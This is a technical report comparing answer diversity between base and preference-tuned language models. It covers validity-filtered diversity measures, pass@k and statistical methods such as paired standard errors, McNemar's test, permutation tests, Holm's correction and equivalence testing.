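The parameter d controls how long the tail of rare answers is, and α controls how evenly the probability is spread. Both are chosen from the data. With d = 0.5 and α = 1, the formula gives a missing mass of 0.50 for the base model and 0.27 for the tuned one. Raising α to 10 gives 0.73 and 0.60. With only ten draws, such assumptions about the tail can affect the estimate as much as the replies do.

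### When to stop drawing

To rank two models across a benchmark, a researcher usually makes better use of computation by taking ten draws on each of several hundred questions than by taking hundreds of draws on ten questions. The researcher can then report the average missing mass and the rarefied number of answers. According to Liu, the public data include the group assignments for each question, so anyone could compute both for this pair.

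Describing the answers to a single question takes far more draws. To bring the missing mass below 5%, a model with 58 equally likely answers needs about 170 draws, and one with 1,000 needs about 3,000. The Good-Toulmin formula forecasts how many new answers another tn draws would bring:

t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

For five more draws in the worked example, t is 0.5, and the formula forecasts 3.75 new answers from the base model and 0.73 from the tuned one. Vipulanandan and colleagues note that the formula can become unstable when t is above 1, so it shouldn't be used to forecast beyond a doubling of the sample. In their own example, they report a forecast of 1.000 new meanings from five more replies, but that is only the first term, and the full formula gives 0.78.

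Fresh draws give a firmer basis for stopping than a forecast does, though a forecast can help with planning. A workable rule is to take 100 draws from each model, group them by answer, and then add batches of 100 to both, counting the replies in each batch whose answer had not appeared before that batch. Sampling stops when each model has had a batch with no new answers, or after eight extra batches. If a model's missing mass is still above 5%, a batch of 100 has less than a 0.6% chance of bringing nothing new, so the chance of any such misleading batch among the eight stays below 5% for each model. If every batch from a model brings new answers, its number of answers should be reported as "at least" the number seen.

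Estimating entropy requires a stricter limit on the missing mass than 5%, because even a small missing mass can be spread over very many answers. In one simulation by Bastos and Montalvão, 1,000 draws missed 859 of 1,000 possible outcomes, which together had less than 5% of the probability. These outcomes could still account for up to 0.46 of the 4.37 nats of entropy and caused most of the plug-in estimate's error.

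## Programs and stories: counting only the valid outputs

Liu gave a model credit for every differently worded reply, whether or not it answered the question. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested how the ranking of base and tuned models changes when only valid outputs count. Most of their evidence comes from programs, because a computer can check whether a program runs and whether two programs do the same thing.

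### Programs with no set purpose

Shypula and colleagues took 108 programming-contest problems and removed the goal from each one. In each prompt, they described the input, gave an example and asked for a function that does something with the input. If the input is a number, one acceptable function squares it, and another counts how many times it must be halved to reach 1.

A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and produces some output. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on every test, however different the code looks. The output types must match too, so a function that returns 4 and one that returns 4.0 count as different. Even a function that returns its input unchanged is valid, and a function that adds 1 and one that adds 2 count as separate answers.

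Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. *Effective semantic diversity* is the number of different valid programs divided by the total number written. If 20 of the 32 programs run and those 20 behave in 12 different ways, the score is 12/32, or 0.375.

For stories, the researchers used 100 prompts and a language model as judge. The judge rated each story's quality V from 0 to 1 and the similarity of pairs of stories on the same scale. A pair then scores

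V(g) × V(g′) × (1 − similarity)

Two excellent copies of one story score 0, and so do two unrelated stories of no quality.

The study covers 19 models: the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models at two sizes each, and 15 tuned siblings, some from Meta and the rest Tulu models. Shypula and colleagues group the tuned models by their last training method (SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning (RL)), so the Tulu 3 models in the RL group were also trained with DPO. They used three prompt templates: one without examples, one with two examples, and one with two examples and written-out reasoning. In each comparison, they used the same template for both models.

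### Three measures, different winners

The table gives the programming results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A positive value means the second model in the comparison scored higher, and values above 0.8 or below -0.8 are conventionally considered large. "All outputs" is the average distance between vectors that represent the code, whether or not the code is valid. "Valid only" is the share of pairs of valid programs that behave differently.

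| Comparison | All outputs | Effective semantic diversity | Valid only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then SFT | −0.42 (p = 0.34) | 1.36 | |
| Base, then DPO | −2.37 | 1.10 | |
| Base, then RL | −2.12 | 1.54 | |
| SFT, then DPO or RL | −1.86 | 0.77 | −1.31 |
| SFT, then RL | −2.29 | 2.49 | −3.12 |

The base models are more diverse than their preference-tuned siblings when the measure ignores validity, but they are the least diverse group by effective semantic diversity. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models produce more repeats than SFT models do. The paper makes this comparison only between tuned models, so it doesn't show where the base models would rank.

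The advantage over SFT is less general than it looks in the table. For DPO alone, the gain in effective semantic diversity over SFT could be due to chance (d = 0.39, p = 0.27). When Shypula and colleagues compared DPO and RL directly, they found no clear difference (d = −0.14, p = 0.30). RL's gain over SFT looks much larger than DPO's, but the two comparisons with SFT use different models, since only the one for DPO includes Tulu 2.

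The comparison of SFT with RL has a p-value of 0.004, the smallest the Wilcoxon test can give for nine paired comparisons. The nine comparisons come from three pairs of models, each run with three templates, and two of the model pairs share the same SFT model. The result is consistent across these comparisons, but they cover only one training recipe.

Shypula and colleagues also tried a stricter validity rule that required a program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. The gain from SFT to RL remained large (d = 3.14), but DPO now scored higher than RL (d = −0.44, p = 0.039). Small differences between tuning methods can therefore depend on what counts as valid.

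Another test varied the temperature for three Llama 3.1 models. The base model was the most diverse by the vector measure, although very few of its programs were valid. Effective semantic diversity was low at both ends of the temperature range, because a model repeats itself when the temperature is too low and writes broken programs when it is too high. The best temperature may differ between siblings, so it makes sense to compare them across the whole range.

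The published tests on stories also favour preference tuning over SFT, with an effect size of 1.54. This is hard to reconcile with the scores in the paper's appendix, where the RL models beat their SFT versions in only four of nine pairs and averaged 18.7, compared with 19.4 for SFT. Meta's own tuned models scored below their base models in 10 of 12 pairs in the appendix. These scores may also cover other writing tasks, since Shypula and colleagues tested arguments and brainstorming too, but until someone explains the mismatch, the programming results are the better evidence.

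### How all three results can be true

Suppose a base model and its tuned sibling each write 100 programs for one prompt, and all the failed programs differ from one another.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs | 10 | 80 |
| How they divide | Ten different programs, once each | One program 61 times, 19 others once each |
| Different outputs, valid or not | 100 | 40 |
| Different valid programs | 10 | 20 |
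| Chance that two valid programs differ | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The base model produces more distinct outputs overall and never repeats a valid program. The tuned model repeats one program most of the time, but it still produces twice as many distinct valid programs because its outputs are valid eight times as often.

The last three rows answer separate questions:

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
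| Diversity of all outputs | How much does the text vary, mistakes included? |
| Different valid answers in a fixed number of draws | How many usable answers does a given amount of sampling produce? |
| Spread of the answer distribution, given validity | When the model succeeds, how does it divide its probability among the valid answers? |

The number of different valid answers matters to someone who wants story ideas or synthetic training data. Finding out whether tuning made a model favour one valid answer over the others requires measuring how its outputs are spread across those answers. The diversity of all outputs, valid or not, is useful mainly for methods that look for disagreement among replies, such as the error detectors that interested Liu.

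With M for valid mass and q(a) for the answer distribution, the expected number of different valid answers in n draws is

Σ [1 − (1 − M q(a))ⁿ], summed over the valid answers

A model can therefore raise this number by succeeding more often or by spreading its successes more evenly. With a single draw, the formula reduces to M, so the spread doesn't matter. With very many draws, every valid answer eventually appears, so only the number of valid answers matters.

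Which model produces more distinct valid programs can depend on the number of draws. Suppose the base model produces a valid program 10% of the time, with 1,000 equally likely possibilities. The tuned model produces one particular valid program 61% of the time and divides another 19% equally among 100 others. In 100 draws, the base model would produce about 10 different valid programs and the tuned model about 18. In 1,000 draws, the base model would produce about 95 and the tuned model 86, and in 10,000 draws, about 632 and 101. Shypula and colleagues used 32 draws, so their finding that preference tuning increases effective semantic diversity applies to small numbers of draws. They note that some kinds of model may run out of new programs sooner than others.

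They also divided each model's score by its number of parameters and found that models with around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient. This measure strongly favours small models because the score can't exceed 1. A model with 70 billion parameters can reach at most 0.014 per billion parameters, and a model with 500 million exceeds that with one valid program in 32 draws.

### Equal numbers of valid draws

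In the example, all ten of the base model's valid programs are different, while the tuned model's 80 valid programs include only 20 different ones. Dividing the number of different programs by the number of valid ones gives 1.00 and 0.25, but repeats become more common as a sample grows, so this ratio puts the model with more valid programs at a disadvantage. Rarefying the tuned model's sample to ten valid programs leaves about 3.4 different ones on average. The fair comparison is therefore 10 with 3.4, which reduces the gap from a factor of four to about three.

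Shypula and colleagues noticed this problem and switched to pairs for the valid-only analysis. For independent draws, the share of pairs that differ has the expected value

1 − Σ q(a)²

at any sample size from two upwards. The price is that common answers dominate the result. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and divides the rest among 100 others, the value is 0.19. If all 100 others merged into a single answer, it would still be 0.18.

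Their definition for pairs would be misleading if applied to all outputs, because it gives a full point to any pair with one valid and one invalid program. A model that always writes the same program but makes an error that invalidates it half the time would score 0.5, and fixing those errors would lower its score to 0. Removing the invalid programs eliminates these pairs.

Restricting the analysis to valid outputs can also mean that the two models are measured on different sets of questions. Measuring spread takes at least two valid outputs, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time will produce fewer than two in 16 draws on 51% of questions. The questions that remain for the base model tend to be the ones on which it succeeds most often.

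This alone can make identical distributions look different. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and for both models, two valid answers differ 10% of the time on the easy questions and 60% of the time on the hard ones. If the base model has enough valid answers only on the easy questions, its average is 0.10. The tuned model's average over all 200 is 0.35, so tuning seems to have more than tripled the spread, even though both models have the same spread on every question. A researcher can avoid this by using only the questions on which both models have enough valid outputs and stating how many questions that removes. The result then describes only questions that the base model can already answer.

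### How much of Olmo 3's loss remains among correct outputs

Karouzos and colleagues applied a validity filter to six of their Olmo 3 tasks. For each model, they computed average semantic diversity over all 16 outputs and again over the correct ones, using questions with at least two correct outputs. The drop among correct outputs, as a share of the total drop, indicates how much of the loss is more than the removal of mistakes:

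| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions with checkable format rules | 83.4% |
| Three sets of maths problems | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP, short Python problems | 38% |
| HumanEval, programming problems | under 10% |

Fixing mistakes reduces overall diversity even if the correct answers don't change. Suppose the average distance is 0.10 between two correct outputs and 0.40 for pairs that include a wrong one. A model that is right half the time then has an overall diversity of 0.325, because only a quarter of its pairs contain two correct outputs. If tuning raises accuracy to 90% and does nothing else, overall diversity falls to 0.157, while diversity among correct outputs stays at 0.10.

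The pattern across tasks partly reflects what each task accepts as correct. IFEval checks only format, so correct replies can contain almost anything, and tuning can remove a lot of variety. Correct solutions to a programming problem have less variety to lose because they must all do the same job.

The low figure for HumanEval also depends on the measure. Think's correct HumanEval solutions scored 0.53 on a comparison of code structure, where 1 means that two programs share no structure. Karouzos and colleagues contrast this with 0.89 for the base model and the RL-Zero models, but that figure comes from MBPP, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two problem sets.

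On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the reported diversity score for the base model's correct outputs is equivalent to 1.7 distinct solutions. The tuned models, Think and Instruct, score 1.3 to 1.6 on most of the tasks. The base model had about 8.5 correct outputs per question and the tuned models about 15. The score tends to rise with the number of outputs, so the comparison probably understates how much less varied the tuned models' solutions are.

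### What pass@k measures

Programming and maths benchmarks often report *pass@k*, the share of questions on which at least one of k draws is correct. With c correct outputs among n draws on a question, the standard unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k outputs picked from the n are all wrong. This is the rarefaction formula with every correct output treated as the same answer.

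All the Olmo 3 models reached a pass@16 of 94% to 97% on GSM8K, but their accuracy with a single attempt was 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the base model can already solve nearly all of these problems and that tuning made it more reliable.

For one question, the true value of pass@k is 1 − (1 − M)ᵏ. This depends only on the valid mass M, so pass@k does not measure diversity. A model scores 100% whether it always writes the same correct solution or writes a new correct one every time.

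A model's pass@16 on a benchmark also depends on how its valid mass varies between questions. A model with 50% average accuracy has a pass@16 of almost 100% if it is right half the time on every question, but 50% if it is always right on half of the questions and never on the others. This may explain why Instruct had a higher pass@16 than Think on HumanEval (98.2% compared with 95.7%) despite lower single-attempt accuracy (81.2% compared with 87.7%). The difference in pass@16 is four problems out of 164.

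Karouzos and colleagues also looked at majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer among the 16. It raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. They attribute Think's small gain to its near-identical correct answers, but Think was already at 93% and could gain at most 7 points. A better comparison is their test on algebra problems, where two models both had about 49% accuracy. The one with twice the diversity among correct outputs gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. Even this doesn't show that diversity among correct solutions caused the larger gain. A correct answer wins the vote when it is more common than any single wrong answer, so the gain depends on how widely the wrong answers scatter.

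### When one response contains several answers

So far, each response has counted as one answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025), Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that this count can make a tuned model look narrower than it is, because one of its long responses may contain answers that the base model spreads over several short responses.

Suppose a base model and its tuned sibling are each asked ten times what to do about a cold. Each of the base model's replies suggests one remedy, with six different remedies across the ten replies. The tuned model gives the same list of eight remedies every time. The base model gives more distinct answers if we count whole responses (six to one), but the tuned model gives more if we count individual remedies (eight to six).

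Lake and colleagues compared Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, both with 7 billion parameters. They used 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They also gave the base model a prompt with instructions and three worked examples, which makes it behave more like an assistant without any change to its weights. These are the results for the disputed questions:

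| | Base | Base with examples | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between responses to one question | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Average length, relative to the base model | 1 | 5.5 | 11.1 |
| Helpfulness, from 1 to 5, rated by GPT-4 | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |

The chat model is therefore less diverse by the usual measure. To see whether it had dropped anything useful, Lake and colleagues compared each chat response to the forum questions with five base responses. They measured how much of each base response the chat response covered, using both shared words and GPT-4's judgment. The base responses with the most content missing from the chat response tended to have low helpfulness ratings. The helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat response contained.

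Lake and colleagues also had GPT-4 label responses to the disputed questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's responses took one side, while the chat model's usually presented both and varied less between draws. They describe this as a shift from *distributional pluralism*, where different draws give different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where one response sets out the range of reasonable views. They conclude that quality control and merging information explain most of the apparent loss of diversity.

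The word measure is weak evidence for this because it is a Jaccard similarity, which depends on length. If a base response has 30 different words and all of them appear in a chat response with 200 different words, the score is only 0.15. A short base response therefore seems to contain a lot of content that the chat response lacks, and short responses also tend to get low ratings for helpfulness. GPT-4's coverage ratings don't have this flaw, but the only human check on them was a small review by the researchers. The published prompt is for scoring missing information, so its scale is the reverse of the coverage scale in the main text.

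Five responses are too few to show that no useful view disappeared. A view that appears in 10% of the base model's responses will be missing from all five 59% of the time. Lake and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes rare views even rarer. The helpfulness rating also applies to the whole response, so a response with a low rating can contain a good point that the chat model never makes.

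A second experiment tested whether prompting could make the base model reproduce the chat model's responses. The best prompt on the forum questions included a summary of the chat response. With it, the closest of five base responses had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat response, compared with an average of 0.34 between two chat responses. This shows that the base model can write such responses when the prompt summarizes them, but not how often it would write them without such a prompt.

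Lake and colleagues caution that their results cover two English datasets and models of at most 7 billion parameters. Presenting both sides is also not always an improvement, as with their question about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

Researchers comparing long responses should therefore state what unit they will count before sampling. For advice, they could count the different correct recommendations in one response and across ten. The first count shows how many recommendations a person gets by asking once, and the increase across ten shows how many more they get by asking again. Longer responses have room for more recommendations, so researchers should report the average length with both counts.

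## Paired tests on a shared set of questions, and the limits of small samples

Researchers usually score both models on each question, for example by counting the different valid answers in ten draws. They subtract one model's score from the other's and average the differences over the questions. Chance affects that average because each model could have given other replies and the researchers could have chosen other questions.

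### The question is the pair

Some questions allow many answers and others only a few, whichever model replies. If both models answer the same questions, much of this variation cancels when we take the difference between their results on each question.

The individual replies don't match up in this way because their order is arbitrary. The base model's seventh reply is no more related to its sibling's seventh than to its sibling's third. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, therefore treats each model's replies to a question as interchangeable. With ten replies from each model, Wang's formulas use all 100 possible pairs instead of matching only first with first, second with second, and so on.

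A shared random seed doesn't create pairs either. The seed fixes the random numbers that the sampler uses to pick tokens from the model's probabilities. The siblings have different probabilities, so the same number can pick different tokens, and once it does, the two replies continue from different texts. Wang calls fixed seeds brittle because they work only on exactly the same model. Separate seeds are safer because the formulas below assume that the two models' draws on a question are independent.

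A study can repeat its measurement at three levels:

| What the researcher adds | What becomes more precise | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Draws on a question | Each model's answer distribution for that prompt | These two models differ on this question |
| Questions | The average difference for one pair | This pair differs on questions of this kind |
| Pairs, preferably from different families | The average difference across pairs | Tuning usually has this effect |

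Ten draws on each of 200 questions give 2,000 replies per model, but these replies still cover only 200 questions and one pair of models. A claim about tuning in general needs tests across model pairs and families, like the sign tests in the game study.

### Standard errors for paired differences

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas that many later papers build on. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two models' scores on question i, with each score averaged over the draws, and let d̄ be the mean difference over n questions. The paired standard error is

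SE = √[ Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

and the usual 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 SE. Compared with two separate samples of questions, pairing lowers the variance of d̄ by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a question. The gain is large if the models find the same questions easy.

Wang calculates the smallest significant difference between two models on the 164 problems of HumanEval. If each model is right about half the time, that difference is 11 percentage points without pairing and 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many draws lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

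The paired formula assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage or the same question in ten languages. If c labels the groups, Miller's clustered version is

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σᵢ (dᵢ,c − d̄) )² ]

The clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction make it larger. On real data for single models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading test, by 1.88 on a multilingual maths test and by 3.05 on another reading test. Diversity studies are prone to clustering because researchers often make prompts from a template. Two hundred prompts made by rewording 20 questions ten times each may provide little more information than 20 prompts.

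*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors come out too small when there are few clusters. With a single cluster, the deviations always add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. A researcher would get this result by treating prompts that all ask for a random integer, and differ only in the range, as one cluster. To address this, the paper borrows an estimate of the variation between sources from earlier evaluations.

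### How many questions a study needs

Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models. For each model, σ² is the variance of a single draw's score on a fixed question, averaged over questions, and K is the number of draws per question. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

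Miller's worked example contains an error that affects its conclusion. Miller assumes that the two models' expected scores each have a variance of 1/12 and that their correlation is 0.5, and ignores noise from the draws. Under these assumptions, ω² is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points therefore takes about 727 questions, rather than the 969 on which Miller bases the suggestion that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

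Wang corrects a different problem, which arises when a researcher estimates ω² from a pilot study with few draws. The observed variance of the dᵢ includes noise from the draws, so the researcher has to subtract it:

ω² ≈ Var(dᵢ) − σ²_A/K_A − σ²_B/K_B

If ω² is 1/12, each σ² is 1/6 and the pilot has five draws per question, the observed variance will be about 0.15, which is 80% too high. More questions don't help, because every question has the same bias. In a test on maths problems with five draws each, Wang found an error of about 70% without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions. The paired standard error doesn't need this correction, because it should include the noise from the draws.

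### More questions or more draws?

Suppose a researcher can afford 2,000 draws from each model and wants to compare their valid mass. With ω² = 1/12 and both σ² = 1/6, Miller's formulas give these results, in percentage points:

| Questions | Draws per question | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
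| 400 | 5 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 6.6 | 18.4 |

For a score that needs only one draw, such as validity, new questions are always more useful than repeated draws if both cost the same. The table also shows that a researcher who ran 200 questions with ten draws each and treated the 2,000 differences between draws as independent would report a standard error of 1.4 points when the true one is 2.4.

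Questions aren't free, though, because someone has to write them and check how the replies are grouped. If preparing a question costs as much as c draws from each model, the best number of draws per question is

K = √[ c (σ²_A + σ²_B) / ω² ]

With the same variances and c = 25, this gives ten draws.

Measures of variety also need more than one draw. Two draws are enough to estimate the share of pairs of replies that differ, but they give only one pair per question. Five draws give ten pairs, which cuts the variance from the draws by a factor of 2.5 to 10, depending on the answer distribution. A count of different answers is defined for a given number of draws, so that number has to stay fixed.

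When a model's probabilities are available, as in the studies of random integers and game decisions, σ² is zero and extra draws are unnecessary. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions. In a study of answer distributions, lowering the temperature would change the distributions being measured.

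### Yes-or-no results: McNemar's test

Liu compared the two models on TruthfulQA by checking, for each of 200 questions, whether all ten replies fell into one group. They did for 2 questions (1.0%) with the base model and 57 (28.5%) with the tuned one.

McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions, on which the two models get different results. Let b be the number on which only the tuned model has a single group and c the number on which only the base model does. If neither model were more likely to have a single group, each discordant question would go either way with probability ½. The two-sided p-value is then

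p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b+c), summed over k from 0 to the smaller of b and c

with a maximum of 1. This is the exact version of the test. McNemar's original version compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-square distribution and is only approximate.

The published rates don't say how many of the base model's two questions are also among the tuned model's 57. But b − c is 57 − 2 = 55 in every case, which leaves three possibilities:

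| Base model's single-group questions that the tuned model shares | b | c | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1 | 56 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0 | 57 | 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Chance in the choice of questions or draws can't explain a gap like this, but the prompt formats or the grouping rule could still explain part of it. Liu also used the first 200 questions of the benchmark, not a random 200, so applying the result to the remaining questions requires assuming that they are similar to the first 200.

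The same rates would be much less convincing with 20 questions, where the expected numbers of discordant questions are 0.2 in one direction and 5.7 in the other. If all the discordant questions go the same way, p is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625 with five of them and 0.031 with six, so a study needs at least six to reach the 5% level. If Liu's rates were the true ones, slightly fewer than half of 20-question studies would reach it.

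Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test to check whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. One side is enough because they only want to detect a decline. The one-sided p-value for five out of five is 0.031, so a researcher could easily make a weak result look significant by switching from a two-sided test. Picking the side after seeing the data in effect doubles the false-positive rate.

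Pairing helps most when the two models' results vary together across questions. For a model and its compressed copy, each with about 50% accuracy and different results on 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. In Liu's data, pairing barely changes the standard error (3.3 points without it and 3.2 or 3.3 with it). The base model's answers to a question almost never form a single group, so the two models' results have little variation in common.

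The number of discordant questions also determines the test's power. Under the normal approximation that Kübler and colleagues use, a two-sided test with 80% power to detect a ten-point difference needs about 235 questions if 30% are discordant, and about 94 if 12% are. They recommend dropping questions on which two models are unlikely to differ. In their tests, this cut one benchmark by almost half but kept most of the discordant questions. It saves computation when the only aim is to detect a difference, but it exaggerates the average difference, so it doesn't suit a study of how much tuning narrows the answers.

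### A score for each question

When each question has a numerical score, such as entropy or the number of different answers, a sign-flip permutation test is a good default. If the models were interchangeable, the difference between their scores on each question would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test flips the signs of these differences at random many times and counts how often their mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean. The Wilcoxon test, which the game study used, does the same with ranks in place of the differences.

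The choice can matter in small samples. Suppose the base model gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 more answers than its sibling on seven questions, and 9 fewer on an eighth. There are 2⁸, or 256, patterns of signs, so a researcher can compute the p-values exactly:

| Test | What it uses | p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Which model is ahead on each question | 0.07 |
| Wilcoxon | The ranks of the differences | 0.20 |
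| Sign-flip permutation | The differences themselves | 0.24 |

The single large reversal hardly affects the sign test but strongly affects the mean. Since the tests address slightly different questions, the researcher should choose one before seeing the results. A researcher who wants to test the average loss of variety should use the permutation test.

Sign-flipping is valid only if the same procedure produces both scores, so the researcher should first rarefy the counts of distinct answers to the same number of valid replies for both models.

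To get an interval for the size of the difference, a researcher can bootstrap the questions. The program draws n questions with replacement, keeps all of both models' replies to each chosen question, recomputes the difference and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the questions are clustered, the program has to draw whole clusters. For a simple average, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary, and Wang shows that it agrees closely with the variance formula and the sign test in large samples. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two average numbers of answers.

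These methods treat the questions as a sample from an unlimited supply. The uncertainty is smaller if the researcher ran a random n of a benchmark's N questions and draws conclusions only about that benchmark. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) multiplies the bootstrap standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which lowers it by about 5% when n is a tenth of N and by about 29% when n is half of N.

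### Two answer distributions on one question

A single question gives no pairs to compare, but a researcher can still test whether the two answer distributions differ by pooling all the valid replies, shuffling the labels "base" and "tuned" among them, and recomputing the TV distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a TV distance at least as large as the observed one. Sampled TV distance is biased upwards, but the shuffled samples have the same bias when the distributions are equal, so the test needs no correction.

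Suppose a researcher asks each model for a prime ten times and groups all answers other than 7 together. The base model outputs 7 three times and its sibling outputs it eight times. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.50, but p is 0.07. With 20 draws each and the same proportions, p falls to 0.004.

The test extends to many questions if the program shuffles labels within each question and adds up the TVs. A significant result then means that the models differ on at least some of these questions, but it doesn't show that they would differ on questions outside the set. Sign-flipping the TVs can't show this either, because the TV between two models is never negative. A claim about similar questions needs a score that can be positive or negative, such as the difference in entropy.

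### Several metrics, claims of no difference and early stopping

A study that measures valid mass, entropy, number of answers and semantic diversity has four chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and tuning had no effect, there would be a 19% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level.

Holm's method corrects for this. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, the adjusted values are 0.036, 0.06 and 0.06, so only the smallest remains significant. The method is valid even when the metrics are correlated, as measures of variety usually are. The correction must cover every test the researcher ran, including any that don't appear in the paper. For example, *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph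 Question Answering* (2026) applies the exact McNemar test to every pair of five models, ten tests per outcome, and reports adjusted p-values with the direction of each difference.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their published accuracy on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although the smallest of the three uncorrected p-values was about 0.022. Results for individual questions weren't public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test. A paired test would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

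The paper introduces a Python library, also called evalci, for most of the tests described here. It takes a table with one row per question and model, and runs the exact McNemar test, sign-flip permutation test, cluster bootstrap and Holm's correction. Chandrahas checked the routines against independent software or full enumeration. The library's quick power calculation ignores pairing, but a slower simulation accounts for questions that are hard for both models. There is no Wilcoxon or equivalence test, and the label-shuffling test compares average scores, so a test based on TV needs a few extra lines of code.

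A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that two siblings are equally varied, since a non-significant result doesn't show this. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a margin below which a difference wouldn't matter, say 5 points. The claim holds at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between -5 and 5 points.

One study might have 20 discordant questions out of 200, split 10 to 10, and another 2 out of 20, split 1 to 1. McNemar's test gives p = 1 for both. The 90% interval is about ±3.7 points for the larger study and ±11.6 for the smaller one, so only the larger study supports a claim of no important difference. A margin is also useful when the result is significant. Wang describes two models with expected accuracies of 60% and 61% on every question. With enough draws, that difference will be significant even if it is too small to matter.

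Researchers can also create false positives by adding data until a result becomes significant. If tuning has no effect and a researcher tests at the 5% level after 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200 questions, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. With ten equally spaced tests it is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of questions in advance. A researcher who wants the option of stopping early can instead divide the 5% by the number of planned tests, which keeps the overall false positive rate below 5%. With five planned tests, each would need p below 0.01 to count as significant.

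### Normal-approximation intervals with few questions

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation fails for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

They simulated evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy. For each kind of comparison, they drew 100 true values at random and generated 200 datasets per value at each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

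For a single model and 100 questions, the normal interval covered the true value 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. In the same setting, with all accuracies from 0 to 1 equally likely, an exact calculation gives coverage of about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three. With three questions, the model gets all of them right or all of them wrong half the time, and the interval then has zero width.

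The simulations also covered clustered questions and pairs of models. Bowyer and colleagues show the coverage for pairs only in charts, but they report that both the normal and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the nominal level in small samples. The 20-question example above has the same problem. Its five discordant questions all go one way, and Miller's formula gives a difference of 25 points with a 95% interval from 6 to 44. This interval excludes zero, although the exact test gives p = 0.0625.

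Their alternative for pairs is Bayesian. It starts with every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely for each model and a prior that favours a positive correlation between the two models' results. The program then takes these steps:

1. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior.
2. For each combination, it computes the probability of the four possible results on a question: both models right, only the base model right, only its sibling right, or neither.
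3. It weights each combination by the probability of the observed counts.
4. It resamples the combinations according to these weights and takes the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy.

This takes a fraction of a second. In this report, "right" can stand for any yes-or-no result, such as whether the replies form a single group, but the method doesn't apply to scores such as entropy.

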